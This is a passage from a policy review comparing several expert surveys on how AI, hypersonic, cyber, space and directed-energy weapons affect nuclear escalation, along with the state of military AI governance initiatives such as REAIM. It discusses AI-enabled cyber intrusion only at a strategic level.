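Onderco returned to informal agreements in *What does global military AI governance need?* (Javadi and Onderco, 2024), an article about military AI in general that compared two initiatives from February 2023. The Netherlands hosted a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where 57 states, including China, endorsed a call to action. On the summit's last day, the United States launched its own political declaration, which 51 countries had joined by January 2024.

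Javadi and Onderco preferred REAIM to the American declaration, which they saw as a way to build a coalition against China. REAIM included companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. They wanted the UN to take charge eventually and thought REAIM's open, less political approach could help lead to binding rules.

REAIM has since lost much of the broad support that made it appealing. The Carnegie Council (2024) reported that 61 countries endorsed the second summit's document, reportedly including the United States, but China did not. According to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, fewer countries endorsed the third summit's document, no superpower supported it, and the summit ended with no sign of whether there would be another. RSIS thinks the Netherlands and South Korea, the middle powers that started REAIM, could still keep it going.

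## How later studies compare with the survey and use it

The study closest to a repeat of the survey appeared within months of the article. Jaeck, then a research intern at the Peace Research Center Prague, wanted to know whether experts outside the West would answer differently. Jaeck narrowed the questionnaire to AI and invited 145 experts who worked on nuclear issues and AI. Eleven gave usable answers between July and September 2021, eight in writing and three in interviews. Two of the eleven were Western, and some of the others had studied or worked in the West.

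### Jaeck's follow-up on AI

The clearest result was that ten of the 11 experts doubted that AI would replace nuclear weapons in carrying out strategic tasks. The other thought it somewhat likely. A Japanese expert said that AI weapons would have to be as destructive and reliable as nuclear ones. This result agrees with the original survey, and it doesn't depend on the two Western respondents, because at least eight of the nine non-Western experts shared the doubt.

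The 11 experts split about evenly on whether AI could carry out strategic tasks at all. Jaeck presents this as the only difference from the original respondents, who were more sceptical, and links it to a trend in non-Western countries, particularly Japan and India, towards giving AI more responsibility. The split is thin evidence for that link. If about half the experts, five or six, thought AI could carry out such tasks, then between three and six of the nine non-Western experts did.

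The experts also seem to have understood the question in different ways. Those who saw potential mentioned tracking missile launchers and submarines, gathering intelligence and calculating risks. Critics from Latin America replied that humans should remain responsible for strategic tasks and that AI belonged in tactical operations, where politicians could supervise it more easily. The two groups may not have disagreed about the technology, since the first was describing what AI can do and the second what it should be allowed to do. Onderco and Zutt's respondents may have understood the question in yet another way.

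Jaeck's experts generally expected AI to raise the risk of inadvertent escalation, though four were neutral because they thought it too early to tell. A Chinese interviewee worried that an adversary could feed a system misleading information, causing a state to misjudge its enemy's intentions. Another expert cited the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that very complex systems fail in ways their designers do not foresee. Experts from Japan and the Middle East were less worried than those from China and Latin America, but there were fewer than two non-Western respondents per region on average, so these are differences between individuals rather than regions.

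An expert told Jaeck that some countries believe greater risk makes their deterrent more credible. A government that thinks this way could agree with every warning about escalation and still want the technology, which is a problem for both surveys.

### A second difference?

Most of Jaeck's experts also thought that AI had more impact on nuclear deterrence and disarmament than other emerging technologies. Onderco and Zutt's respondents had expected AI to affect inadvertent escalation less than cyber capabilities or hypersonic weapons. Jaeck does not count this as a difference from the original survey, though at first sight it is bigger than the difference Jaeck does report.

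The two results are compatible because the questions were different. Jaeck asked about disarmament as well as deterrence, and an impact could be good or bad. An expert who thought AI the least likely of the three technologies to start an accidental war but the most useful for inspecting missile bases could rank it last in Onderco and Zutt's survey and first in Jaeck's. Jaeck also describes AI as the "most promising" of the technologies, which suggests that the ranking reflected benefits as well as dangers.

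Jaeck had also chosen experts partly for their work on AI and then asked them mainly about AI, which probably made it seem more important. Some of them objected to the comparison because AI works together with cyber and space systems. The sample is too small to settle much. If six of the 11 experts favoured AI, the smallest possible majority, and the 11 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 79%. The same calculation gives a range of 62% to 98% for the ten who doubted replacement. The doubt about replacement is therefore reasonably secure, but the higher rating for AI is tentative and worth testing with a larger group.

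### Three surveys with other designs

Other researchers divided the technologies more finely than Onderco and Zutt did. In *Weapons of Mass Distortion*, Favaro (2021) had 61 experts judge how ten technologies might affect a crisis between the United Kingdom and another nuclear-armed state over the next ten years. The experts answered 14 questions about each technology they knew well, such as whether it could help deliver a disarming first strike or shorten the time for decisions. On average, each expert scored fewer than four technologies, so about 23 experts judged each technology.

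Weapons that physically destroy satellites had the highest average impact, at 3.84 out of 5, followed by satellite jamming and spoofing (3.75), hypersonic missiles (3.73), deepfakes (3.71) and AI-powered cyber operations (3.69). These five averages span only 0.15 points. AI for intelligence and surveillance scored much lower, at 2.75.

Favaro was more interested in the kinds of risk than in the ranking. An algorithm grouped technologies that had received similar scores across the questions, and it produced four clusters:

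- deepfakes and satellite jamming, which distort information;
- hypersonic missiles, anti-satellite weapons, AI-powered cyber operations, robot swarms and satellites that approach other satellites, which compress the time for decisions;
- directed energy weapons, such as lasers, which could thwart an attack;
- small satellites and AI for surveillance, which illuminate what an adversary is doing.

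Hypersonic missiles and AI-powered cyber operations thus fall in the same cluster, though Onderco and Zutt wanted to control each by different means. The two views are compatible. In its summary of the study, the European Leadership Network recommends more traditional arms control for this cluster and a policy of no first use for strategic cyber operations.

Favaro considered the distorting technologies the most worrying because they combined high impact with high feasibility, meaning how easily the United Kingdom could adopt them. This measure is a poor guide to the danger from other countries. Hypersonic missiles scored lower on it than deepfakes, even though Russia had already deployed a hypersonic glider.

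Favaro also discusses the British government's 2021 decision to set a cap of 260 warheads instead of lowering its ceiling to 180 as planned, partly because of new "technological and doctrinal threats". The government also reserved the right to review its promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states if emerging technologies came to have effects comparable to those of chemical or biological weapons. At least in this case, new technology gave a government a reason to rely more on nuclear weapons, which fits the scepticism of Onderco and Zutt's respondents about whether new technologies might replace them.

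Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022), in *Negative Multiplicity*, ran a more extensive survey in Hamburg, with fewer participants than Onderco and Zutt's. In autumn 2021 they gave 30 experts, all based in Western Europe or North America, 54 questions on each of twelve technologies. The experts looked ahead to 2040 and considered US relations with Russia and with China. Many questions came in pairs, one about how far a technology could help and one about how far it could do harm.

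The four technologies the experts thought most likely to destabilise a crisis were anti-satellite weapons, AI for information warfare, directed energy weapons and hypersonic weapons. They feared, for example, that an attack on early-warning satellites could look like an attempt to blind a country before a nuclear strike. They also expected AI in cyber operations and in weapons to do more harm than good. But they thought AI for command, intelligence and surveillance would on balance make a crisis more stable, because a clearer picture of events would reduce the chance of misunderstanding.

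This optimism partly reflects who answered. Favaro and colleagues note that many of the benefits the experts named came from strengthening the United States and its allies against their rivals, which experts in Beijing might not count as benefits.

Ellison and colleagues published the third survey at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies in 2025. Its 25 experts came from Europe, North America, South Asia, East Asia and South Africa. The table gives the percentage of experts who scored each technology's impact at 4 or 5 out of 5.

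| Task | Hypersonic | Cyber | Space | AI | Directed energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarming first strike | 68 | 24 | 62 | 24 | 14 |
| Surprise attack aimed at quick defeat | 56 | 14 | 47 | 19 | 9 |
| Disrupting the enemy's targeting and analysis | 16 | 52 | 81 | 66 | 5 |
| Deceiving sensors | 4 | 52 | 38 | 52 | 19 |
| Disrupting communications | 24 | 81 | 85 | 42 | 38 |
| Delegating launch authority | 0 | 19 | 19 | 42 | 0 |
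| Concealing forces | 4 | 19 | 42 | 28 | 19 |
| Protecting forces | 20 | 23 | 47 | 19 | 33 |

Hypersonic weapons rank first for both kinds of attack but matter little for anything else. Cyber capabilities are mainly a means of interfering with command and communications. AI ranks first only for delegating launch authority, and ties with cyber capabilities for deceiving sensors. Space capabilities rank first or second in nearly every row.

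Some of the gaps between technologies are too small to mean much. The percentages for hypersonic weapons are consistent with 25 answers and those for the other technologies with 21, so a few experts probably skipped some questions. For a first strike, hypersonic weapons would then lead space by 17 of 25 experts to 13 of 21. A high score can also reflect a benefit, because a technology that hides a country's missiles may make its second strike more secure.

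### Why the rankings do not line up

Comparing these results with Onderco and Zutt's can't settle who was right about hypersonic weapons, because even within the Hague figures the weapons' rank depends on the task. They come top for a first strike, but averaged across all eight tasks they fall to fourth with 24%, behind space with 53% and AI and cyber with about 36% each. The average is also flawed, since it treats concealing forces as equal in importance to a disarming attack. Onderco and Zutt's respondents had to do some weighing of this kind themselves.

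The categories also differ, since Onderco and Zutt asked about AI as a single technology, while Favaro scored three uses of it separately. The scores for deepfakes, AI-powered cyber operations and AI for surveillance average 3.38, well below the 3.73 for hypersonic missiles, even though the first two score almost as high as the missiles. A low rating for AI in general can therefore hide a high rating for some of its uses.

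Surveys with similar methods can give different results. Directed energy weapons ranked eighth of ten in the London survey. The Hamburg survey, held less than a year later with the same lead researcher, placed them among the four most destabilising technologies. The London experts considered a British crisis with a ten-year horizon, while the Hamburg experts considered the three largest military powers with a horizon of nearly twenty years.

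The later surveys, however, give good reason to think the original list was too short. Weapons that destroy satellites scored above hypersonic missiles in London and were among the worst technologies in Hamburg, and space capabilities dominated the Hague results. Hypersonic weapons might not have come first in 2020 if that survey had included space capabilities. They still rank near the top whenever the question is about a first strike or a crisis, which supports the original respondents' concern about them, though not the exact ranking.

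### How other authors use the article

The article has had a modest reception. Jaeck based a study on it, but other authors tend to cite it for a single point, usually something other than the ranking.

Favaro and colleagues cite the survey for the idea that the attitudes of politicians and military leaders influence a technology's effect. It is a little surprising that they do not compare their results with the survey's, since it covers much the same subject and they describe public data on the impact of emerging military technologies as very rare. In the London study, Favaro had cited Onderco and Zutt's 2020 commentary for the related point that the risk depends on how states apply a technology in the nuclear field. That idea helped to justify asking about particular uses of AI.

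David Allison and Stephen Herzog (2025), who write about AI and nuclear proliferation, cite the article when discussing monitoring technologies that may offset the gains new technology brings to states seeking nuclear weapons. They use its hopeful argument about verification but not its ranking. Jaeck borrows the questionnaire and also cites the article on the danger that states adopting AI could increase the advantage of striking first.

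These choices make sense because a ranking from one group of experts at one moment goes out of date, while a claim about how leaders' attitudes or better monitoring affect nuclear risk can be useful in other arguments.

### What has changed since 2020

Hypersonic weapons are less novel now than when the experts in both of Favaro's surveys gave their answers. Russian forces later said, in 2022, that they had used them in Ukraine. Their use in a conventional war gives some evidence about how the missiles perform, but hardly any about how a government would react to one that might be carrying a nuclear warhead.

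Cyber capabilities have also matured. In February 2026, Trinkunas and Lin wrote that cyberweapons were closer to being fully incorporated into armed forces than AI, whose military uses were still evolving. They added that Russia's cyberattacks on its neighbours, including Ukraine, had raised fears for the security of nuclear command and control.

The judgements about AI were always likely to become outdated fastest. Favaro and colleagues cite a review of forecasts made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The forecasts were fairly accurate overall, but more accurate for technologies with physical effects than for those that gather and process information. An expert in 2020 could use a glider's speed and height to estimate its effect on warning times, but had no comparable way to estimate what AI software would be able to do six years later.

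AI's role in hacking makes it even harder to rate AI and cyber separately. Many intrusions rely on a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Ellison and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI-enabled cyber weapons might exploit newly found flaws and rewrite their own code without a human operator. By late 2026, AI models could find and exploit flaws in real software.

The change could also affect when intrusions happen. Suppose a skilled team used to need six months to find a way into an early-warning network. The team would have to start well before any crisis, and its government would have time to consider whether the operation was wise. If an AI system can do the same work in a week, a government could order the intrusion during a crisis, when the other side is most likely to take it for preparation for a nuclear strike. Smaller states without such a team might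 also be able to attempt it.

Defenders can use the same systems to find and repair flaws first. But Ellison and colleagues also warn that defensive software that strikes back automatically might hit an adversary's command system within milliseconds, before anyone has considered how the adversary would interpret the strike.

Nuclear networks are also harder to reach than ordinary ones. The most sensitive are usually "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to the internet. Ellison and colleagues note that a complex attack on them often needs a human agent or other direct access, which an intelligence agency may spend years trying to obtain. AI can speed up the search for a flaw without making that access any quicker to obtain, so its effect is likely to appear first in less protected systems, such as suppliers' computers and the commercial networks around nuclear forces.
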